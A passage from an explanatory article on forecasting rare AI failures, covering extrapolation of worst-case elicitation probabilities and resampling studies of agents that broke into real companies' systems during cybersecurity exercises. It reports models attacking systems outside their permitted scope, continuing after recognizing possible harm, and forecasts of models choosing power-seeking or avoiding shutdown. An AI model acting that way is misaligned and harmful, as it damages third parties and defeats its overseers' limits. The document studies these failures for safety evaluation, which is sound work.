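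ln(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n queries, they find the score that a share 1/n of queries should exceed and convert that score back to a probability. The straight line implies that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. The table shows an invented example in which that factor is two thirds. Its last two rows are forecasts.

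| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

A developer who tested only a thousand queries would probably see no failures, but could still predict that a deployment of 100,000 queries would include one that fails once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information, using Claude models from 2024. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, and 72% of the time across all the numbers of queries they tried. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 in 60 could mean anything from 1 in 6 to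 1 in 600, but such a forecast is still far more informative than a count of zero failures.

Jones and colleagues also forecast whether a model would choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, depending on the instructions a company had given it. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by an average of five percentage points. However, the model chose between two written options, and they caution that it might behave differently in open-ended situations.

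The largest deployments in the experiments were a thousand times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but they have not shown this. They also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source, so the method does not account for changing websites. Pernice and Aranguri add that the trend may reflect how much prompts differ from one another more than how much a model's behavior varies in one situation. That is a fair description, but it matters less for a shopping agent, whose developer needs to know how bad the worst of 100,000 checkout pages will be.

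A bigger obstacle is measuring the small probabilities. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues chose a specific harmful sentence and read its probability directly from the model. An agent that reasons before acting can reach the same purchase through many different lines of reasoning, so its developer has to estimate the probability by running the agent many times on each page. A purchase with a probability of one in 10,000 will rarely appear in 100 runs. In a smaller experiment that used repeated sampling, the forecasts were right three times in four about whether the worst query's probability would exceed 50%.

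A forecast of the worst page also leaves out the small risks of ordinary pages, which add up just as the risks of repeated steps do.

### An unlucky draw or a likely act

After an incident, investigators can resample to find out whether the action was unusual for the agent. They rerun the agent from shortly before the action, sometimes after editing what the model has just read, and count how often it does the same thing. If a harmful action recurs in one run out of 1,000, it was an unlucky draw. If it recurs in 800, the policy makes it likely, and lowering the temperature might make it even more common. OpenAI could have tested Operator's egg purchase this way, by replaying the recorded pages from the moment the agent switched to Instacart.

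Anthropic used resampling in its September 2026 assessment of the four break-ins, which are separate from the cases in the October report described earlier. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

In one case, an internal research model recognized the name of a real company, declared it off limits and stopped. When Anthropic reran it from that point for up to ten actions at a time, it backed off in only 5.5% of runs and continued in the rest. The first transcript alone is therefore poor evidence that the model stops once it realizes that it could harm someone.

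Even 5.5% is less reassuring if the model has an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, because it would then stop within 500 actions about 94% of the time. If instead 5.5% of runs stop early and the others never do, the share that stop stays at 5.5% however long the runs last. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

In the edited reruns, the model never backed off when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and it always backed off when Anthropic added to its reasoning a statement that the situation was real. Giving the model a way to stop also made a large difference, at least in the reruns. When new instructions let it end the task without penalty if its environment had failed, it gave up every time within four turns of losing its original target.

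In a second case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It did so in four runs, which suggests this was not just chance. In reruns without edits, it acted against the company's systems about 69% of the time. Adding a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and what remained was mostly harmless reading. A direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

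The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch stopped it in 90% of reruns if it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. A test that covers only the first few steps after an instruction could therefore make an agent look much safer than it is over a long task.

Reruns include whatever the model did earlier in the transcript, so Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise and ran it from the beginning. The only solution was outside the permitted scope. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 committed at least one severely harmful act in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Even for the newer models, severe harm was far too common to treat as a rare result of random sampling. The rates depend on the scenario as well as the model. In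 a different set of simulated tasks, which the models could not finish without crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it about 60% of the time and Mythos 5.1 almost never did.

Anthropic warns against reading these percentages as rates for real use. In the harmful runs, the models had written, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way, so it is unclear whether they would have done the same to real systems. In the original incident, however, Mythos 5 had also called its surroundings simulated when they were real. The software that ran the scenario tried to provoke bad behavior, which probably raised the rates. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute figures because other models graded most of the results.

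The chance of harm in deployment is the product of two probabilities:

P(harm) = P(situation arises) × P(harmful act in that situation).

The simulation estimates how often the agent acts harmfully in a comparable situation, but not how often such situations arise. If one arose in one episode in 100,000, a rate of 82% would mean about eight harmful episodes in a million, and a rate of 33% about three. Anthropic does not know how often such situations arise, and considers this behavior unlikely in ordinary use. Before the incidents, its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.
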